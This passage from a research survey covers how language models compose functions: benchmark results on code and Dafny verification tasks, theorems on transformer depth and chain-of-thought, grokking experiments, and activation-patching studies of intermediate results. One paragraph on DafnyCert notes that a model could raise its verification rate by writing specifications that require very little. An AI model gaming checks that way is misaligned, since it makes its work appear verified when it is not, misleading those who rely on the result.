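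In clone equivalence, the model compares two chains and says whether they always give the same result. The researchers built each non-equivalent case by including exactly one pair of functions that differ. A model can get these right by finding that one difference, whereas to confirm that two chains are equivalent it has to check every pair. Averaging the two kinds of question hides how differently the models did on them:

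| Model | Equivalent, 1 pair | Equivalent, 10 pairs | Not equivalent, 1 pair | Not equivalent, 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 97.7% | 45.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 97.7% | 51.3% | 93.0% | 94.0% |

On the equivalent chains, both models scored far below the 79% baseline at ten pairs. They increasingly answered "not equivalent" when the functions matched. The two models behaved in almost the same way, but at ten pairs Kimi-K3's overall score was above its baseline and GPT-5.6-Sol's was below its own.

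Some of the "equivalent" labels could be wrong, because two chains count as equivalent if they agree on every test. Human reviewers had judged 852 of the original pairs to be different, but the tests confirmed only 159 of those, so the tests may well miss real differences. The equivalent pairs had also passed human review, so wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the drop.

Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts at their tasks. On clone equivalence with three pairs, its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 53.8% after training on single pairs alone, and to 56.3% after training on chains as well. On groups of three bugs, it rose from 7.4% to 8.7% and then to 12.5%. The models trained on composed tasks also had more rounds of training, so their extra gains may not come from composition itself.

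CodeWalk and the output-prediction test by Chen and colleagues both date from October 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.6-Sol, so neither set of scores represents the best current systems.

### Writing specifications for several functions

Models score lowest on DafnyCOMP, a benchmark from *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its programs have two to five functions and are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Models get each program without its contracts and have to write contracts that let the whole program pass verification. Of the 400 programs, 300 are simple chains and 100 have branching connections. On the chains, the best model succeeded on 2% within eight attempts, and most models scored below 1%. The same models verified over 58% of programs on earlier benchmarks with single functions.

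A first version of the paper, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), describes how a small omission can break a chain. Suppose one function adds up the digits of a number and passes the result to a function that accepts only non-negative numbers:

```
method digitSum(n: int) returns (result: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures  result >= 0      // without this line, the next call fails
```

Even if a function never returns a negative number, the verifier can't use that fact when checking the next function unless the contract includes it. Contract problems like this accounted for 39% of the 900 failures the researchers classified. Another 22% were contradictions between the code and its annotations, and 14% were faulty arguments about loops or recursion. These last two kinds can also occur in a single function, so at least some of the failures may have nothing to do with composition.

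The comparison with single-function benchmarks has a similar weakness, because it involves different functions. DafnyCOMP uses relatively complex solutions to programming exercises. Its typical program needs seven loop invariants, the facts that must hold on every pass through a loop, compared with about two annotations per program in the older DafnyBench. If a model could verify 27% of these harder functions separately, we would expect it to verify about 2% of programs that combine three of them (0.27^3). Without scores for the same functions tested separately, the 2% doesn't show how much of the failure comes from combining them.

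A verified program can still be wrong if its specification is too loose. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 verified Dafny methods and found that 85% had specifications that allowed more than one result for the same input. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A version that always returns 0 still passed verification, although the original code returns 462 for one of the test inputs. A model could therefore raise its verification rate by writing specifications that require very little. CodeWalk guards against this by restoring the original specifications before grading.

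The first version of the DafnyCOMP paper argued that the near-zero scores reveal an architectural limit of language models. Later results make that unlikely, at least as a general claim. DafnyCOMP tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025 or earlier. In *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the newer GPT-5.5 passed 91.6% of 178 other Dafny tasks with up to five rounds of feedback from the verifier. GPT-5.6-Sol proved 69% of CodeWalk's two-function chains, also with feedback.

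Neither result was measured on DafnyCOMP, whose functions may be harder than CodeWalk's. A useful next test would be to give a current model the same feedback on DafnyCOMP's programs and on each of their functions separately.

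## How much composition can a transformer do without writing anything down?

A transformer can compose a few functions in a single forward pass, and how many depends on its training and how many layers it has. Theorists have proved that a transformer with any fixed number of layers can compose only so many functions if the functions are large enough. These proofs have little bearing on short chains, and one strong model from late 2025 could chain three table lookups in one pass. In experiments with small models, the amount of training data often limits composition long before the number of layers does.

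### Three lookups by hand

Theorists usually study composition as a lookup problem. The prompt lists every value of every function, so the model doesn't have to recall facts or do arithmetic. It only has to find the right entries. Here are three functions on the numbers 1 to 5:

```
x        1  2  3  4  5
f1(x)    4  1  5  2  3
f2(x)    3  5  1  2  4
f3(x)    2  4  5  1  3

f3(f2(f1(1))):    f1(1) = 4   ->   f2(4) = 2   ->   f3(2) = 4
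```

You can't tell which of the five entries for f2 you need until you know that f1(1) is 4, or which entry for f3 you need until you know f2(4), so you have to do the lookups in order.

You can compose functions in fewer rounds by doing more total work. While looking up f1(1), which is 4, you could also combine f2 and f3 into a single table (5, 3, 2, 4, 1), then look up 4 in that table. This takes two rounds instead of three, but you have to work out five combined entries to use one. A chain of eight functions would take three rounds of combining neighbouring tables and one final lookup, instead of eight lookups in a row.

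A transformer moves information between tokens only in its attention layers, so each layer corresponds roughly to one round of lookups.

### Why one layer cannot compose two functions

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single attention layer can't reliably compose two functions if their tables are large enough. Their prompts contain n sentences like "the mother of John is Helen" and n like "Helen is a doctor", then ask for the profession of John's mother. The layer has H attention heads that work in parallel, and each head outputs d p-bit numbers.

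In the proof, three imaginary people simulate the layer together. Faye has the table for f, Grace has the table for g, and Xavier has x and must work out f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

1. Grace can send as much as she likes, so she sends g(x). Xavier now needs just one entry of f, but Faye doesn't know which one.
2. There are n^n possible functions f, and a message of B bits can take only 2^B forms. If 2^B is less than n^n, at least two functions lead Faye to send the same message.
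3. Those two functions give different values for some number z. If g(x) happens to be z, Xavier can't tell which value is right. To rule this out, Faye has to send at least n × log2(n) bits.
4. The output of an attention head is a weighted average over all the tokens. To let Xavier compute it, Faye only has to send the weighted sum for her own tokens (d numbers) and the sum of their weights (one number). For all the heads together, this takes H(d + 1)p bits.

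If the layer always got the answer right, Xavier could find f(g(x)) from those H(d + 1)p bits. Step 3 shows that he can't if there are too few of them:

```
H × (d + 1) × p  <  n × log2(n)      ->   the layer gets some questions wrong
```

With tables of five entries, there are 5^5 = 3,125 possible functions. An 11-bit message can take only 2,048 forms, so Faye needs 12 bits.

For random functions, Peng and colleagues also give a minimum error rate of R / (3n × log2(n)), where R is the number of missing bits. This minimum never exceeds one third, however large the tables are.

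A layer the size of one in GPT-3 has 96 heads of 128 numbers each. If it uses 16 bits per number, Faye's message is 198,144 bits long, and the theorem applies only to tables with more than about 14,300 entries. Two such tables would fill at least 28,600 tokens, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048. A real layer may well fail on much smaller tables, because the proof lets Grace encode her message in any way, while an attention head can only send weighted sums.

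The same argument applies to some questions that seem to need only one lookup. If a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", a single layer can't reliably give the answer at the last token, because it has to get the name "Einstein" from an earlier position before it can look up the birthplace.

### How many written steps does a long chain need?

A short chain of thought gets around this limit. Once the model has written down g(x), finding f(g(x)) is a single lookup. For longer chains, though, Peng and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to:

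```
√( n / (H × d × p) )
```

The proof uses a classic problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each have a function, and they must apply the two alternately to a starting value, as in A(B(A(B(A(0))))). This is easy if they pass each result back and forth, but with even one round too few, they must exchange far more bits. Each written step of the transformer corresponds to one exchange between Alice and Bob, and the size of the layer limits how much they can send.

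For chains with a length of up to one hundredth of that square root, the layer needs roughly one written step per function. For the GPT-3-sized layer, the proof covers even a chain of two functions only if each table has about 7.9 billion entries. The constants come from the method of proof, and the true limits are probably much lower.

Such bounds also depend on how the theorist models attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) assumes that each head picks out a single token instead of averaging over many. Under that assumption, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s requires a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the string's length. With ordinary attention, a two-layer transformer can solve the problem without a chain of thought.

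### More layers

For transformers with more than one layer, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first such limit that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. It applies to decoders, which process each token using only that token and the ones before it. Almost all current language models are decoders.

The functions in their task, except the first, take an extra argument:

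```
i1 = f1(i0)
i2 = f2(w1, i1)
i3 = f3(w2, i2)
```

The prompt lists the last function first and puts the extra arguments w1 and w2 at the end. Without them, a decoder could combine tables in advance, as in the example with five numbers. At the token for "f2(4) = 2", the model could fetch f3(2) from the earlier table for f3 before reading the starting value. With the extra arguments, the entry of f3 to fetch also depends on w2, which the model has not yet read at that token.

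For an input of n tokens, an L-layer decoder can't compose L functions of this kind if:

```
H × d × p  ≤  n^(1 / 2^(4L))

L = 1:  n^(1/16)        L = 2:  n^(1/256)        L = 3:  n^(1/4096)
```

The network's width therefore has to grow as some power of the input length. The proof models each layer as a round of messages between people who each hold part of the prompt. After every round, a large set of tables for the remaining functions would have produced exactly the same messages. After the last round, some of these tables still give different answers, but the final token's output is the same for all of them.

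A decoder with one more layer, L + 1 in total, can solve the task with a width that grows far more slowly, only as a power of log n. A one-layer decoder can do the same if it writes L steps of reasoning. An encoder needs only about log L layers, because every token can attend to every other, including the extra arguments, and combine neighbouring tables.

This result is strong in theory, but for two layers of the GPT-3 size above, it applies only to prompts of more than 10^1,355 tokens. It also doesn't cover plain chains of one-argument functions. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) extends the result to networks that mix ordinary attention layers with a kind that takes less compute.

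### Proofs that rest on conjectures

Other results cover transformers with any fixed number of layers but rest on an unproven assumption, often about two classes of problems called TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0.

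A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. Composing a long series of rearrangements of five objects, like the three tables above, is as hard as any problem in NC1. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can do this for series of every length.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) uses this fact to study a simpler-looking task. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, and the model has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this reliably in one step, or even with a fixed number of written steps. A single-layer transformer can do it by writing down every point along the way.

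| Result | Unproven assumption | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|
| One layer can't compose two functions | None | The tables |
| L layers can't compose L functions | None | The tables |
| No fixed number of layers can follow a chain to its end | TC0 ≠ NC1 | The chain |
| No fixed number of layers can evaluate every circuit | L ≠ P | The circuit |

The last row is from Peng and colleagues. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with very little memory, and P is the class it can solve in a reasonable amount of time. Peng and colleagues suggest that this result helps explain why the models Dziri and colleagues tested failed at long multiplication. But circuits in TC0 can multiply, so the conjecture doesn't rule out a transformer that multiplies. It gives even less reason to expect failures on three-digit numbers.

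### What happens on short chains

These theorems show that any fixed network will fail on some large enough input, but they don't imply that a model will fail on a particular chain of three functions. They also concern arbitrary tables, and many real functions are much simpler. For example, composing two linear functions gives another linear function, which has only two coefficients. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a similar limit for another type of network, and explicitly doesn't claim that the limit applies to every compositional task.

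In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested a problem similar to the theorists' lookup problem. He put a table for each step in the prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model got every chain of two or three lookups right, and more than 75% of chains of four. This result doesn't contradict the theorems, because the model has many layers and the tables were small. Repetition may help because tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole problem, including the question, which gives a decoder some of the advantages of an encoder.

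Chains of facts that the model has to remember are much harder. One of Greenblatt's two-step questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. These are his results for immediate answers:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions but was perfect on three lookups from tables, so the number of steps alone can't explain its errors. However, recalling a fact may take more layers than finding it in a table.

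The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. Because the filler doesn't depend on what the model has worked out so far, it allows more parallel computation but adds no sequential layers. By contrast, the blank steps that helped Saxton and colleagues' LSTM did add sequential computation.

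### Learning to chain two facts

A proof that a network can solve a task shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training also has to find them.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on made-up facts. Their main example had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The model saw every individual fact and many two-step combinations during training, then had to answer new combinations in one pass. After 14,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of its training examples correctly but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations. It became almost perfect on those only after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

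The explanation that Wang and colleagues give is that memorising is quick to learn but takes up more room. They kept 5% of the facts out of all two-step training examples. For the remaining 38,000, the training data had 7.2 combinations per fact:

```
memorise every combination     38,000 + 7.2 × 38,000   =  311,600 facts to store
learn to chain facts           2 × 38,000 at most      =   76,000 facts to store
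```

Training penalises large parameters, which favours the more compact solution in the long run. With 18 combinations per fact, the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning its training data.

The compact solution needs two copies of the facts because the model looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones. When both facts in a question were from the 5% that never appeared in combinations during training, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps, because training hadn't required it to store those facts in its later layers. Sharing weights between layers improved the results, as expected from the argument of Csordás and colleagues.

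A second task, comparing two people's ages, supports this explanation. The model could look up both ages in the same layers at the same time, and it did learn to compare people who had never appeared in a training comparison. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a model can grok without developing a chaining mechanism and can develop one without grokking.

Larger models can have the same trouble with new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing anything down, but could succeed when one of them was real. Real facts probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, so the models may have stored them where either step could use them.

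### How much data do longer chains need?

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended this kind of experiment to chains of three and four facts. They trained twelve-layer models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In the larger version, there were 20 relations like "teacher" and 100 people to start from. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions:

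| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The last column is more encouraging, because the share of questions the model had to see halved with each additional step. Both trends are rough, since the researchers tested only three lengths and never used fewer than 20,000 questions. The threshold was sharp. On four-step questions, the model scored 6% with a million examples and 100% with two million.

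The model needed so many examples mostly because there were so many possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations in every four-step question were always the same, 20,000 examples were enough.

The order of training mattered too. Models that learned two-step questions first, then three-step, then four-step, needed 100,000 four-step examples. Including the easier questions, they needed 232,000 examples in total instead of 2 million. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start didn't reduce the number of four-step examples needed.

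Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using a smaller set of facts and enough data for a twelve-layer model to succeed:

| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each extra step took about one extra layer to reach 90%. The researchers also proved that if the starting person doesn't affect which tokens the model attends to, a chain of k steps needs at least k / (8pdH) layers, where d is the width of the whole network. For their twelve-layer model at 16 bits per number, this bound requires a second layer only when a chain has more than 1.18 million steps. The bound agrees with the direction of the table's trend but doesn't explain it.

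*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise theory of how much data two-step tasks require. The model must learn f2(f1(a, b), c), where f1 and f2 are random tables, from examples that show only a, b, c and the final answer. Suppose that in the training examples, the (a, b) pairs (1, 4) and (3, 2) give matching answers for every c that appears with both. A model could infer that the two pairs are interchangeable and use examples of one to predict answers for the other.

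If a model needs to see k such matches before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, and each input can take n values, the number of examples it needs grows as:

```
n^c,   where  c = 2.5 - 0.5/k        k = 1:  c = 2        k = 2:  c = 2.25
```

In experiments, the exponent was 2.26 for two steps and 2.58 for three, so doubling n required about 4.8 and 6.0 times as much data, respectively. The exponents stayed the same for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models don't need less data for such tasks. But training the model to write out the intermediate results lowered the three-step exponent to 1.76. This doesn't establish whether the model's answer depends on what it wrote.

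Writing out the steps helped less when one input affected the answer in two ways. In a variation of the task, b goes into f2 as well as f1. Two pairs with the same f1 value can then give different answers if their b values differ, so the training data contains far less evidence that the pairs are interchangeable. Even when trained on almost every possible combination, a model that gave only the final answer took 36,000 passes through the data to reach 96%. Models that wrote out the intermediate result did better but still made mistakes after as much training as the ordinary two-step task required.

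## Do models compute intermediate results internally, and do they use them?

Models compute some intermediate results internally, and in several experiments changing one of them changed the answer as predicted. The clearest evidence comes from models recalling two facts in a row and from very small networks trained on a single task. The evidence is weaker for arithmetic in pretrained language models, where researchers can often decode a partial result from the internal vectors, but one careful test found almost no sign that the next step used it.

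### Partial results in Saxton's transformers

Saxton and colleagues inferred from accuracy alone that their networks used "shallow tricks". In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) looked inside two transformers that Schlag and colleagues had trained on the Saxton dataset. Russin's team wrote roughly 200 problems for each of six forms of expression, such as (x1 + x2)/x3, with single digits for the x's and answers between 0 and 20.

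Russin and colleagues used distances between vectors to test whether the vector at an operator encodes that operator's result. If the vector at the "+" sign encodes the sum x1 + x2, the vector for a sum of 8 should be closer to the vector for a sum of 9 than to the vector for a sum of 15. They measured the correlation between the distance separating two vectors and the difference between the two partial results, which was about 0.31 in both models. When they compared an operator's vectors with the result of a different operator in the same problem, the correlation was only 0.12 in one model and 0.17 in the other.

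This suggests that the models handle the parts of an expression separately, but it doesn't show that they compute the sum. If the "+" vector contained only copies of x1 and x2, it would be like a point on a grid. Nearby points have similar sums, so for random digits the correlation would be about 0.6 even if the models never added the numbers. The comparison with other operators doesn't rule this out, because those operators' results also depend on other digits.

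The signal was also a poor guide to accuracy. On expressions of the form x1 + x2 * x3, the model that did much worse had the stronger signal for the product:

| Model | Accuracy | Correlation for the product | Correlation for the whole expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP-Transformer | 92% | 0.132 | 0.502 |
| Standard transformer | 38% | 0.251 | 0.381 |

The standard transformer may have computed the product and then failed to add x1, or the signal may not have affected its answers. Nobody intervened on the vectors, so the experiment can't show which. The same model scored 98.5% on (x1 + x2 * x3)/x4, even though it usually got x1 + x2 * x3 wrong on its own. It therefore probably didn't solve the longer expression by first evaluating the bracket in the same way it evaluated that expression alone.

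### Two ways to get from a film to a year

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied general-purpose language models on 18 two-step tasks, including these:

| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Country of a landmark, then its capital | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |
| Drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible | responsibl | lbisnopser |

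The prompt had ten worked examples and no instructions. On four of the tasks, the researchers compared the compositionality gap across a wide range of models:

| Models | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
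| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their scores don't measure what they can do in one pass.

Part of the gap arises because the model must also work out the rule from ten examples, a third step that the separate tests of f and g don't measure. When the prompt began with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2.", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

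Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how a model gets its correct answers. The logit lens converts vectors from earlier layers into word scores the same way the model converts its last vector. The researchers scored an intermediate result 1 if it was the top word, 1/2 if it was second, and so on. They also looked for g(x), because a model can double 922 first and then add 200.

In Llama 3 (3B), 82% of the correctly answered examples had a peak score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The intermediate result was therefore usually either almost absent, which the paper calls "direct" processing, or clearly visible, which it calls "compositional" processing. Nearly all the opposite-then-Spanish examples were compositional, nearly all the film examples were direct, and the examples of adding 100 and then doubling were a mixture.

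Across tasks, the strength of this signal explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). The intermediate result was also clearly visible in many wrong answers, so a model can evidently find f(x) and still get g(f(x)) wrong.

A better predictor of direct processing was the geometry of the model's word vectors. Each word has one vector that the model uses when reading it and another that it uses when writing it. If the same offset leads from every input's vector to its answer's vector, the model could add that offset to the input and reach the answer without first computing f(x). The researchers fitted an offset for each task on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. Tasks where the offset fitted better showed a weaker signal for the intermediate result (r² = 0.65). The researchers suggest that a model can learn a frequent combination as a single function, and that it composes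 only the combinations it hasn't learned this way.

This is plausible, but the correlation is based on only 12 tasks, because the model got too few examples right on the other six. The correlation also fell to 0.30 with a different decoding method. In addition, an arrow may fit well simply because a task's answers are alike. If all the answers are birth years, an arrow that points towards years in general will land fairly close to each of them without identifying the right one.

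### How activation patching works

Decoding can't show whether the answer depends on a value, so researchers test this with activation patching. They save a vector from one run of the model (the "source run"), start a "base run" on a different prompt, and replace the vector at the same place with the saved one. The base run then continues normally.

Here is how this could work for the three functions from the start of the report. The source run changes f and g but keeps h:

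```
Base run:     f(x) = 2x + 3     h(x) = -5x - 8     g(x) = 7x - 4
              x = 2   ->   7   ->   -43   ->   -305

Source run:   f'(x) = 2x + 5    h(x) = -5x - 8     g'(x) = 7x + 1
              x = 2   ->   9   ->   -53   ->   -370

Base run with 9 in place of 7:
                           9   ->   -53   ->   -375
```

The new answer shows what the patched vector contributed:

| Answer after patching | What it suggests |
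|---|---|
| -375 | The base run used the 9 and applied its own h and g |
| -370 | The patch carried over the source's answer |
| -300 | The patch carried over g', which the base run applied to its own -43 |
| -305 | The answer doesn't depend on anything that differed at that place |

The most informative result is -375, because it is the answer to neither prompt. The source run changes g as well as f for this reason. If both runs used the same g, the source's own answer would be -375, and the experiment couldn't show whether the model used the 9 or copied the source's final answer.

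The patched vector might contain the constant 5 from f'(x) = 2x + 5 rather than the result 9. Later layers could then compute 2 × 2 + 5 = 9, and the answer would still be -375. A source run with x = 1 and f'(x) = 2x + 7 would be a better test. It also produces 9, so copying the 9 would still give -375, but copying only the x would give -235 and copying only the 7 would give -445.

### Patching from German into Spanish

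Khandelwal and Pavlick used the same four-way comparison in an appendix. They took a vector from a run that found a word's opposite and translated it into German, and put it into a run that did the same in Spanish with another word. Suppose the Spanish run starts from "bogus" and the German run from "philosophical", whose opposite in their data is "practical". These were the average changes in the scores for the four possible answers:

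| Possible answer | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | Spanish for "authentic" | -0.95 |
| The original opposite in the source's language | German for "authentic" | -0.40 |
| The source's opposite in the original language | Spanish for "practical" | +0.20 |
| The source's answer | German for "practical" | +0.24 |

The increase for the Spanish word for "practical" is evidence that the model used the opposite as an intermediate result, since nothing in the source run called for Spanish. But the increase is small, and the source's own answer rose slightly more. The patch removed the old answer much more effectively than it produced the predicted new one.

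The other tasks gave weaker results, with smaller effects for going from a product to its maker's headquarters or chief executive. When the researchers patched from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double", the main increase was for the source's final answer, as with the -370 in the numerical example. The effects were also smaller on examples with no visible intermediate result, as expected if the model processes those examples directly rather than compositionally.

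The researchers replaced only one vector, always at the same typical layer and relative position. If a model stores its intermediate result in several places, or at a layer that varies between prompts, this method will underestimate how much the model uses that result.

### A country that the model has but doesn't read

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a value that affects the model's answer at one position in a prompt but not at another. The prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a city is located. The model never writes the country's name, so it has to work out the country internally. If the base run uses Lyon and the source run uses Osaka, a successful patch from the source run into the base run changes the answer from Paris to Tokyo.

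Merin replaced only the part of the vector that distinguishes countries with the same part from another country. At the last token of the city's name, this produced the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. At the last token of the whole prompt, the same replacement never did, although Merin could identify the country there 92% to 100% of the time from layer 12 onwards. Even replacing the entire vector at that token had no effect through layer 20. A researcher who only decoded the country at the end of the prompt would have found it in a place where it doesn't affect the answer.

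The answer to both prompts was a capital, though, so this experiment has the same ambiguity as a source run that doesn't change g. Each country has one capital, and the word "capital" comes before the city in the prompt, so the vector could already contain the capital instead of the country. A source prompt whose answer was the country's currency would help separate these possibilities.

Failing to decode a value is weak evidence that it's absent. Merin made ten versions of each of a set of word problems, differing only in the last digit of one number. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe identified that digit only 12% to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. After Merin subtracted the average of the ten versions' vectors, which removes what they share, a probe identified the digit 79% to 97% of the time on average, depending on the model. The digit was present in the original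 vector, but other information had hidden it. The missing film directors in Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiment could be hidden in a similar way.

In one of the models, the same token also had a readable trace of an irrelevant colour word. If a vector has traces of nearly everything in the prompt, a probe that seems to find a sum may instead be reading the numbers being added.

### Does a language model pass on a partial sum?

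Merin also tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step arithmetic, with answers given immediately. In the pairs of problems, the final answers were the same but the intermediate results were different, as in this example:

```
Base:     b = 3 + 2 = 5     a = 1 + b = 6
Source:   b = 3 + 1 = 4     a = 2 + b = 6

If the base run receives b = 4:     a = 1 + 4 = 5
```

Merin replaced the vectors in every layer at all five tokens between the end of b's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model worked out b at its equation and passed it along those tokens, the answer should have become the predicted 5, which is the answer to neither problem. The answer changed to the predicted one in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the vectors at the token for the number that differed in b's equation produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

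So the model depended on the numbers in b's equation but almost never passed on their sum by itself. Probe results would have suggested otherwise, since a probe at the last token of the prompt could decode b with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value.

The model may still pass on something else, such as the finished answer. In pairs with different answers, replacing the same five tokens gave the source's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the "=" just before the answer. The numbers in the question stopped mattering only after layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to combine them very late. Merin points out that the model might have memorised a table of answers for such small problems. These findings come from one model and single-digit arithmetic, so results could well differ for larger numbers.

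It is even harder to tell whether a model uses an intermediate result when that result can also be worked out from the answer and the inputs. Merin tested Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times, on word problems whose answer is a + b - c. Just before the last digit of the answer, the model's vectors contained a faint signal for a + b. But a + b is also the answer plus c, so the model might have found the answer another way and then combined it with c. Replacing the signal changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. This effect is too small to settle whether the model uses the signal.

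### A small network that looks up and adds

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied a network simple enough to trace almost completely. It's a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, and it solves problems like this:

```
c = 1,  b = 17,  a = 42,  b + 19 = ?     ->     17 + 19 = 36
```

The network has to look up b, which gives the intermediate result 17, and then add. Addition is modulo 59, so the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 59. The researchers removed about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from the training data, whether the numbers appeared directly or through variables. The trained network scored 99.4% on the removed pairs and 99.6% on problems that put certain variables on a side of the plus sign where they had never appeared in training.

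The first of these tests is a little easier than it looks, because the researchers seem to count 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 as different pairs. About 70% of the removed sums would therefore still be in the training data in reverse order. But even if every error fell on the remaining 30%, the network would get 98% of those sums right.

It solves a problem in three stages:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number takes in the name of its variable, and the "=" token takes in the two things to add.
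2. In the second layer, the "=" token finds the number stored with the right variable name.
3. The network's only MLP, a part that processes each token position separately, adds the two numbers.

Most of the evidence for this account is observational. It includes the attention patterns, the similarity of vectors in problems with the same sum, and probes that could read the answer after the MLP but not before it. The closest thing to an intervention was a test of the adding part alone, in which Exoo and colleagues removed the lookup and gave the rest of the network each pair of numbers directly. The network produced the right sum for 99.94% of the pairs, or all but about two.

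That test shows that this part of the network can add. It doesn't directly show that the full network's answer depends on the 17 it looked up. A patching experiment could check this by replacing what the "=" token receives for 17 with what it would receive for 20. If the answer depends on that value, it should change from 36 to 39.

Observational evidence is much stronger here than it would be in a large language model. The model computes its answer entirely from the vector at the "=" token, and only the MLP and the final conversion into a number come after the lookup. Just before the MLP, this vector was almost the same as the sum of the vectors for the two numbers, whether the problem gave them directly or through variables. The model is therefore unlikely to reach the answer by a separate route.

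The network learned to add numbers before it learned to look up variables. It learned most of the lookup suddenly, after about 5,300 training steps. Until about step 14,500, it failed when one variable appeared in a position it had never occupied in training, because attention from the "=" token to that variable was too weak. In separate runs, the network handled problems with two variables reliably only when they were at least about a fifth as common in training as problems with none.

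A pretrained model may reuse addition in a similar way. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports in *a geometric calculator* that Llama 3.1 8B uses one addition mechanism for several tasks, including "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?"

### Where pretrained models do arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to find out which parts of a model matter for arithmetic. They tested four models with between 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, mainly GPT-J. For each pair of questions, they replaced the output of one component at one token and measured the effect on the two answers:

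```
effect = 1/2 × [ (P*(r) - P(r)) / P(r)  +  (P(r') - P*(r')) / P*(r') ]

r  = the source's answer         P  = probability before patching
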